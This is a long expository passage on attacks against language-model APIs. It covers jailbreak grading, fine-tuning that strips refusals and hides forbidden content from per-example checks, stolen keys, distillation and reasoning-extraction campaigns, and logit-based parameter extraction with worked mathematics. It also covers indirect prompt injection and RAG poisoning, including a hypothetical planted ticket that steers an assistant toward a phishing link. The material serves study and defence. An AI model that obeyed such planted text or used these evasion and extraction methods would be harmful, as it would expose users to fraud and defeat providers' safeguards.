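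The measured success rate also depends on how the replies are graded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested unchanged requests, repeated at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. When the researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 100%. It was 50% with a stricter grader, a model that evaluated the content of the replies, and the researchers' informal reading suggested 42%. More attempts give a lenient grader more chances to count a rambling or useless answer as harmful. Even 42% is a high rate for unchanged requests, and a tester who sees one refusal cannot conclude that the model will refuse the same request next time.

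### Fine-tuning as a way around refusals

A fine-tuning API gives a customer only partial control of the model. The customer chooses the training examples but never receives the weights, and the provider can reject the data, test the fine-tuned model and monitor its use.

According to a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM used OpenAI's public API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20. This compromised the model's safety training, and it then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech. GPT-3.5 belongs to an earlier generation, but *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that all the leading models that customers could fine-tune at the time were vulnerable, and that attackers needed little disguise to get their data past the providers'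 checks. The paper adds that fine-tuning may leave a model's abilities intact where many jailbreaks do not, which matters to an attacker who wants competent help.

Providers now check for harmful fine-tuning at several points. According to its documentation, Microsoft screens the training data on its Azure service, fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, and evaluates the finished model before the customer can deploy it. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an entire job if its filter flags a single example, and that the filter caught the researchers' own disguised data in early experiments. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company also tests all fine-tuned models. Moderating the models' replies can catch some of what these checks miss.

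Most of these checks look at one example or one reply at a time. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) argues that such checks can never be enough. A model can phrase a harmless answer in many ways, and an attacker can train it to encode forbidden information in its choice of phrasing. Each example and reply is then harmless when read alone, and only someone who knows the scheme can recover the information. The researchers demonstrated this on OpenAI's models. A defender would have to examine the whole fine-tuning job instead. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes using an agent that inspects the dataset, questions the model before and after training, and gives the job a risk score.

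OpenAI is closing this route. It stopped accepting new organisations for self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI did not connect the decision with attacks in its announcement. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models, so an attacker whose model passed the checks could keep using it until then.

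### Attacks on someone else's bill

An API user can also do harm by sending requests that are expensive to run. Suppose an ordinary question costs the shop one cent in model and tool fees, and one that triggers a long series of searches costs 50 cents. A script that sends 2,000 of the long requests daily costs the shop $1,000 a day, and if the provider limits how much the shop can send per minute, real customers wait. In the NIST taxonomy, this is an availability breakdown. A developer using their own key would receive the bill, so the attack makes sense mainly for end users of a free service and people with someone else's key.

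Customers accidentally leave API keys in public code, mobile apps, websites and software containers (packaged programs that others can download), where thieves search for them automatically. Anthropic describes brokers who sell the stolen keys to unauthorised resellers of AI access, who use each key until its allowance runs out.

One campaign in the spring of 2026 ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. A single French-speaking actor, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks, and the software companies that serve them. The actor had written a tool that searched public containers for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among the ones that worked, so that the actor's requests to Claude blended in with the rightful owners' requests. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the actor had got into the internal systems of at least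 14. The actor took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform, then built a search engine that let anyone look up members of the targeted movement by name.

Cancelling one key would only have made the actor switch to the next one on the list. Resold access causes a related problem even when nothing is stolen, because many people may be using one account. Anthropic found a newly created account that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. In May 2026 it banned the accounts behind another platform, which gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The operator was back within days. The previous section's calculation, in which an attacker might lose their account with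 each failed attempt, assumes that the loss would set them back.

### The campaigns that providers report

Several of Anthropic's reports describe misuse by paying and non-paying users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August, covered an extortion operation that used the company's coding agent, a North Korean scheme to obtain jobs by fraud, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic programming skills. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, described a group that Anthropic detected in mid-September and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Agents carried out most steps of the group's intrusions, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that this practice had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

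The September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, biological misuse and distillation (another company training its own model on Claude's outputs). It describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anyone engaged with them. In another, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce false stories for livestreams. The operations that reached the most real people supplied material to established state broadcasters.

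Few of these actors seem to have needed the methods described in the jailbreak literature. Most split the work, hid its purpose, changed accounts or asked again in milder terms. When Claude identified a document as material for political defamation, the operator of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform negotiated over the wording and kept building. A group in Yemen had many of its requests blocked while writing guidance software for rockets, but it got enough help to test-fire one. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. The group had also built simulation tools that ran without Claude, so it would still have them after a ban.

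These accounts contain details only a provider could supply, and some have outside support. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own findings on a hotel Wi-Fi attack that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering. The reports also include facts that reflect poorly on the company, such as the weaker performance against divided requests.

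Anthropic's published cases cannot show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose them for being notable and new, and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". A larger sample comes from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. This sample leaves out attackers who split their requests well enough to escape notice, and those who used another company's model or an open one on their own hardware.

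Anthropic also sees only the part of an operation that passes through Claude. It says it can't see an influence campaign after it goes live, and it relies on public sources for what follows. It retains no data for some customers under contract, and the virology platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic itself estimates how much the model helped, and it has a commercial interest in how the public reads those estimates. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic published the September report while planning to sell shares to the public, two days after one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety.

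## API users who copy the model or extract its data

Anthropic's reports also cover customers whose individual requests break no safety rule. Suppose a developer pays for Claude to work through a data analysis and explain each step. If the developer trains a rival model on a million such answers, Anthropic loses part of the advantage it paid for when it trained Claude, yet a reviewer who read any one of the exchanges would find nothing wrong with it. The attackers who split a forbidden project into harmless parts exploited the same weakness in reviewing exchanges one at a time, but this developer wants as many replies as possible to use as training data.

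### What an API user can take

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which AI companies routinely apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when the student's maker lacks permission from the teacher's owner. It requires only that the API return ordinary text. The student can learn from the teacher's answers, its explanations of how it reached them, or the scores it gives other answers, which can be used in reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts).

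Attackers who extract parameters try to recover a model's weights, which a distiller never sees, or facts about them such as the size of a layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between copies that match a model's accuracy on some kind of task and copies that behave like it on every input. Distillers want the first kind. Attackers who extract parameters want the second and need much more precise information from the API, usually the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.

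An attacker who extracts training data wants passages that the model memorised, such as a private email posted on the web. Models are most likely to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. An attacker can supply the beginning of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word, which may take a single request. An attacker with no particular passage in mind must generate and search a lot of text. If one reply in 1,000 contained a memorised passage, 100,000 requests would yield about 100. Identifying those replies is difficult because a model can also make up plausible names and telephone numbers. Token probabilities help, since a model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text it has memorised. The victims are the people the text describes or the owners of its copyright, who may never have used the model.

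The shop's customer tickets are training data only if a model was trained on them. If the assistant merely retrieves them, a customer who wants other people's tickets has to get the search to return them and the model to repeat them. The customer could do this gradually by asking many ordinary questions about late kettle orders.

System prompt extraction interests end users, since developers write their own system prompts. The attack needs only ordinary text and may take only a handful of requests. An attacker can check the result by asking again in a new conversation, since an invented prompt will usually differ the second time. Even if a shop's assistant never recites its instructions, a customer can reconstruct most of its refund rules by asking twenty reasonable questions about what it will refund and when. The harm is small if the prompt only describes the refund policy, but larger if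 it contains a password or if the attacker uses its wording to prepare another attack.

| Attack | What the attacker gets | What the API must return | Rough number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Training examples for another model | Text | Hundreds of thousands to more than 100 million in reported campaigns |
| Parameter extraction | The size or the weights of a layer | Token scores, or a way to work them out | Millions to hundreds of millions for the models tested in 2024 |
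| Training data extraction | Memorised passages | Text; token probabilities help | One for a known passage, many thousands for a blind search |
| System prompt extraction | The operator's instructions | Text | One to a few dozen |

### How output scores revealed a model's last layer

Carlini and colleagues carried out the first attack that recovered exact parameters from a language model sold through an API. The attack uses the model's last step, which computes a long list of scores from a much shorter list of numbers. The model first reduces the whole context to the shorter list, called the hidden state, whose length h is the model's hidden dimension. To choose the next token, it multiplies the hidden state by a large table of weights, W, which has one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while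 h is usually a few thousand.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of two shows why this matters. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "late", (0, 1) for "lost", (1, 1) for "kettle" and (2, −1) for "refund". Three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). Each token's score is the dot product of its row and the hidden state, so "refund" scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for the first prompt.

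| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| lost | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| kettle | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| refund | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only this table of scores. Its third column equals the second minus the first, and the column for any further prompt would also be some mixture of the first two. The number of columns that are not mixtures of the others is the rank of the table. Here it is two, which is the hidden dimension. In general, if Q is the table of scores and H contains the hidden states as columns,

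Q = W × H

and the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It reaches h once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much a table varies in each independent direction. They looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding noise. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The estimate was within one of the true dimension for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

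The attacker can also recover most of W from the scores. In the toy example, the first two columns of the table equal W multiplied by a 2 × 2 table of the first two hidden states, so the attacker knows W up to an unknown 2 × 2 factor. More queries cannot remove this factor completely, because a model with different hidden states and a W adjusted to compensate would give exactly the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) refines the attack by using the model's last normalisation step. This step places all hidden states on a sphere, so the scores lie on a stretched sphere, and fitting its shape reduces the unknown factor to a rotation or reflection.

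No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens, and let developers add a number of their choice, the logit bias, to the scores of chosen tokens. Developers used this to steer what a model wrote. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. If y is a reported log-probability, z is the original score, i is one of the four tokens and R is the reference token, then

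z_i − z_R = (y_i − y_R) − B

Converting scores to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so that amount cancels in the difference between two tokens' log probabilities. Each query revealed four scores relative to the reference token, and repeating it with other tokens filled in the column.

To find a hidden dimension of 2,048, the attacker needs the scores of slightly more than 2,048 tokens for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. At four scores per query, that takes about a million queries. Recovering the whole layer requires the score of every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that would take about 26 million queries, each producing about a word of output. For OpenAI's babbage, which has this hidden dimension, Carlini and colleagues reported using fewer than 4 million queries to find the dimension and fewer than 40 million to recover the layer.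 They paid $2 for the dimension and $12 for the layer. For gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, finding the dimension cost $800. They estimated that extracting the layer would cost $8,000 but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission in advance. It confirmed that every dimension was correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

The attack recovers only the last layer, a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that layer has about 131 million parameters, less than 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath, because the computation there is no longer a simple multiplication. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* goes a little further, showing that if the layer beneath passes its information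 through a narrow bottleneck, the arrangement of the scores can reveal the bottleneck's width.

After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other options, refusing any request that combines a logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack remains possible under that restriction, because an attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the token appears in the output, then infer its score from the bias required. Removing the logit bias entirely would stop all the attacks in the paper, but developers who used it for legitimate purposes would lose it too. OpenAI has since retired the older models whose sizes the paper published.

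### The distillation campaigns

Distillers need none of these options, only the text of the answers, which a provider cannot remove from its product. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could easily exceed. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

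Anthropic published an approximation of a common prompt to show why a single request looks harmless. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned conclusions, and many honest customers write something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Another clue came during MiniMax's campaign, when nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

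Anthropic's later figures are much larger. At the end of June, it accused Alibaba of a campaign between April 22 and June 5, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). In its September 10 report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Some of the periods and companies overlap, so the counts in the table should not be added together.

| Published | Company accused | Period | Reported activity | Accounts or users |
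|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million exchanges | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Over 3,500 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | 5,380 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million exchanges | Not given |
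| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | July 24 and 25, 2026 | 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern | Over 4,000 |

The Alibaba figures, from Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), work out to about 43,000 exchanges per account, or some 470 a day. Exame reports that Anthropic connected the accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. An operation that varied its prompts and spread its requests more thinly would be harder to find, so the published campaigns may be the careless ones.

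The September accusations also involved a different way of collecting prompts. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, which cites Bloomberg, Moonshot forwarded some of its Kimi chatbot customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and used the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests. Real customers' questions are more varied than scripted ones, which should make them better training material and harder to recognise. Forwarding them also exposed customers' private data. Anthropic says the traffic included material from a Chinese police case-management system and, in DeepSeek's case, working credentials for a Russian government database.

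Some distillers may not need an account. Anthropic alleges that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that such transcripts can come from legitimate users, so the provider has nobody to ban and may see no unusual traffic.

### Protected reasoning

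Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers hide these steps or show only a summary, partly because the steps are very good training material. OpenAI calls them protected reasoning, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* notes that they can contain information the final answer leaves out. In reasoning extraction, an API user manipulates the model into reproducing these hidden steps as visible text.

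OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, describes such an operation. The activity began at a low level on July 1 and rose sharply on July 24 and 25, when OpenAI counted the 16,000 requests in the table. That was about four requests per user, so a limit on each account would have caught almost none of them. A later investigation found a related group of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped the activity by July 28. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

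The 16,000 requests were attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not publish a success rate or identify the models involved. The weakness was real, since independent researchers had found related weaknesses in July in the systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after the three companies acknowledged their report.

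On November 20, 2026, OpenAI published test results for its newer models. Automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the attacks came from six attacker models, and that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request.

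For an attacker who is building a collection, the average yield matters more than the chance of at least one success. An attacker making 16,000 attempts would collect 8,640 pieces of reasoning at the measured success rate of 54.0%, but 32 at 0.2%. Collecting 8,640 at the lower rate would take 270 times as many requests, which would cost more and be easier to notice. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. The model and the safeguards also both changed between the two measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Attackers outside the company may also find methods that OpenAI's automated attackers did not try.

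It is less clear how much the hidden reasoning helps a distiller. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKdiario, the first copy usually did better on tests of cyber skills after the initial training. After further training by reinforcement learning, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the second copy did better when both had less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The results support the weaker claim that protection helps in some conditions. They also show that a student can learn a good deal from material no provider can hide.

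### An attack or a breach of terms?

Providers and the US government call adversarial distillation an attack or theft. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that these are hostile names for an accepted practice. Geoffrey Hinton and others formally introduced distillation in 2015, and American universities built well-known models such as Alpaca and Vicuna with data from OpenAI's GPT models. The Fudan article finds no clear legal precedent on whether training on a competitor's outputs infringes the competitor's intellectual property. It also mentions Cursor, an American coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example supports the argument less well because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic has not published Claude's.

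Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Tangermann points out in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* that they trained their models on other people's work, often without asking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This is a good reason to have little sympathy for Anthropic, but it does not settle whether the accounts were fraudulent or what the distillers did with them.

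The word "attack" fits some of this conduct better than the rest. A developer who signs up under their own name, pays for a million answers and trains a competing model on them has broken a contract, but the system has worked as its designers intended. Someone who opens thousands of accounts under false identities to avoid a regional ban also deceives the provider. Extracting protected reasoning defeats a control built into the system, so it is an attack in the usual sense of computer security, even when the attacker's account is genuine. A company that buys old chat logs defeats no control and may never have accepted the provider's terms.

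OpenAI has since made its terms more explicit. From November 20, 2026, they forbid customers to use its models or their answers to train competing systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). The ban also covers scores, rankings and corrections, and applies to anyone who commissions the work or does it for somebody else. The terms separately prohibit extracting protected reasoning. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its permission.

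In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it accepted that legitimate distillation is essential to the field. A committee of the House of Representatives had advanced a bill against "model theft" the day before. The argument that distillation threatens national security depends largely on whether the student model keeps the teacher model's safeguards. A student can learn a teacher's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic warns that the student's maker could then release it to everyone, and that danger would exist even if the maker had broken no law.

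### What the public can check

In September 2026 the US government supported the companies' accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They advised American providers to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

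Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of creating its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations against Chinese companies lacked any actual evidence or legal basis, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accused the United States of a double standard. CSET notes in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

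Anthropic has described its evidence in general terms. It compared IP addresses, payment methods, request timing and metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These are sensible ways to identify a customer, but Anthropic has not released the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the matches or the counts. The counts are also harder to get right because the resellers mix traffic, and Anthropic has to decide which requests from a shared account belonged to the distiller.

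OpenAI offered less evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post, and the company told him it would share nothing more for security reasons. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was related, so the 16,000 requests cannot all be attributed to Moonshot.

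The companies also benefit if their claims are believed. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation explains part of Chinese laboratories' rapid progress and that this strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Still, as with other kinds of misuse, only the providers have the account records.

The joint advisory is more independent than a company's blog post, although the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several periods into one list. They also include the openly released gpt-oss-20b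 among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

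## People who control documents the system retrieves

A provider can ban an API user's account, but someone who writes a document the system retrieves may not have one. Suppose a fraudster files a ticket with the shop about a late kettle and adds a paragraph telling any assistant that reads it to send customers with late orders to a "redelivery" page. The page imitates the shop's login page and steals passwords. Weeks later, another customer asks the assistant about a missing kettle, the search returns the ticket, and the model passes on the link. The fraudster could steal that customer's password without ever using the chat.

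An attacker who controls a document the system retrieves can use indirect prompt injection, which works through the victim's own request. A filter that checks users' messages for bad intent misses this attack because the user making the request has no bad intent.

### Where the idea came from

Until early 2023, researchers mostly treated prompt injection as something a user typed. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, and on test applications they had built. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and the researchers found that instructions on the page could control it even when hidden from the user.

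The researchers compared reading such text to running a stranger's program. This understates the problem in one respect, because a programmer has to write out every step. In their informal observations, the planted text sometimes only had to state the goal, and the model worked out what to say or search for.

Greshake and colleagues also listed ways to deliver the text. An author can publish it and wait for a search to find it, or hide it in a passage that people copy from a website and paste into a chat. An author can also choose the victim, which is usually not possible with a web page, by emailing the text to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. If the assistant can also send mail, a planted instruction could make it forward the message to the user's contacts, whose assistants might do the same. Vassilev and colleagues include such worms in the NIST taxonomy.

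### Four conditions for harm

The fraudster's ticket does harm only if four conditions hold. The search must return it (R). The planted paragraph must survive conversion to text and reach the model intact (T). The paragraph must influence the model as the fraudster intended (I). Finally, the rest of the system must let the model's output do harm (H). The chance that all four hold in one conversation is

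P(harm) = P(R) × P(T | R) × P(I | R, T) × P(H | R, T, I)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The table gives invented but plausible values for a conversation about a late order.

| Condition | What has to happen in the shop | Assumed chance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The ticket is among the few passages the search returns | 5% |
| Intact | The link and the sentence recommending it reach the model together | 80% |
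| Influential | The model gives the customer the link | 10% |
| Harmful | The chat window displays the link and the customer uses it | 50% |

The product is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one conversation in 500. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day about late orders, the ticket affects two customers a day on average until someone deletes it.

The shop can reduce any of the four factors. If its software removes every link to an outside site, the last factor falls to zero for this attack, however persuasive the ticket is. The attacker can also raise the factors one at a time. A ticket written to appear in half of the searches instead of one in 20 would catch 20 customers a day.

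The formula does not assume that the conditions are independent, because each factor already takes the earlier ones into account. But multiplying rates measured on different texts is a mistake, because the ticket that ranks highest in the search may be so oddly written that the model ignores it. A published success rate that covers only part of the chain is also easy to misread. A researcher who pasted the fraudster's paragraph straight into the context and counted how often the model passed on the link would report 10%, which is 50 times the chance of harm in a real conversation.

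### How a search ranks documents

Many RAG systems search by meaning. A program called an encoder converts each stored text and the user's question into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. The system then scores each stored text by its similarity to the question, often using the dot product of the two embeddings, and gives the model the k texts with the highest scores.

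Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question "Where is my kettle?" becomes (0.6, 0.8).

| Stored text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile ticket that opens with a question about a missing kettle | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| Help page on late deliveries | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
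| Help page on returns | (1, 0) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.60 |

If k is two, the model reads the ticket and the page on late deliveries. The score measures only similarity, so the shop's official page does not rank higher for being accurate or for coming from the shop. An author who wants a high rank therefore writes text that closely resembles the expected question. That question is easy to predict for a shop, where hundreds of people ask about late orders in much the same words, and harder to predict for an executive's private assistant.

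Older search methods such as BM25 count the words a document shares with the question and give rare ones more weight. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with an embedding search and with a search that follows links between related documents. The study tested 432 combinations of settings on 100 pairs of similar questions from two standard collections. On average, the attack succeeded 7 percentage points less often with the embedding search than with BM25, and 14 points less often with the link-based search. But the planted passages repeated the question's wording, which is particularly effective against a method that counts words, so the order might differ for another attack.

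When the system retrieved five passages instead of two, planted text reached the model about 9 points more often. Adding a second, clean copy of the database reduced the attack's success by about 4 points, and poisoning the second copy as well raised it by 6. The choice of model had the largest effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 17 points more often than Llama 4 Scout, which more often replied that it could not answer.

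### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of such attacks. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants a few texts in the collection that the system searches. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the model. Each text has one part meant to get it retrieved and another meant to make the model give the false answer. If the attacker knows nothing about the encoder, the first part is the question itself, because repeating the question makes the text similar to the query. GPT-4 writes the second part, a short passage that presents the false answer as fact.

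Zou and colleagues tested 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attacker's answer appeared in 97% of replies on Natural Questions, whose collection has about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The models tested are now old, but the researchers also tried simpler attacks, which show what each part of the attack contributes.

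| Planted text | Natural Questions: planted share of what the model read | Natural Questions: success | HotpotQA: planted share | HotpotQA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

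A passage containing only the question was always retrieved but almost never changed the answer, so a high rank does little for an attacker unless the passage is also persuasive. On Natural Questions, the false passage without the question made up only half of the retrieved text but still changed the answer more than two-thirds of the time.

The first column also shows how much the test favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker planted five, so in the full attack nearly everything the model read was false, and it had little else to compare the falsehood with. Even without an attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions correctly. Planting five matching texts might be feasible on the open web, but would be more conspicuous in the shop's archive.

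### What later work confirms and limits

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks became much weaker in a realistic system.

The first is conversion. Most systems cut long documents into chunks before indexing them, and a cut within a planted passage can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that influences the model's answer. Hu and colleagues tuned their system for accuracy and settled on 128-token chunks. AuthChain, the strongest of the earlier attacks they tested, used passages of about 115 words, which would fill or overflow such a chunk. Pereira and colleagues found that chunk size made almost no difference, but the two results are compatible because they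 compared 512 tokens with 768, and both sizes leave plenty of room for a short passage.

The second reason is that people don't ask questions in the exact words an attacker expects. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' success by a further 40–50%.

Hu and colleagues then overcame the weakness of the earlier attacks by training a small model to write passages that still worked when cut in two or when the question changed. One such passage succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for AuthChain, and rewording reduced its success by only 7%. Although they trained the small model entirely on stand-ins for the target's encoder and model, its passages succeeded 86–92% of the time against the models they tried, including DeepSeek's and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

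The size of the collection may also matter. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Size alone can't explain this, because Zou and colleagues' original attack succeeded in collections of millions. Adding documents hinders the attack only if some of them match the question better than the planted text does.

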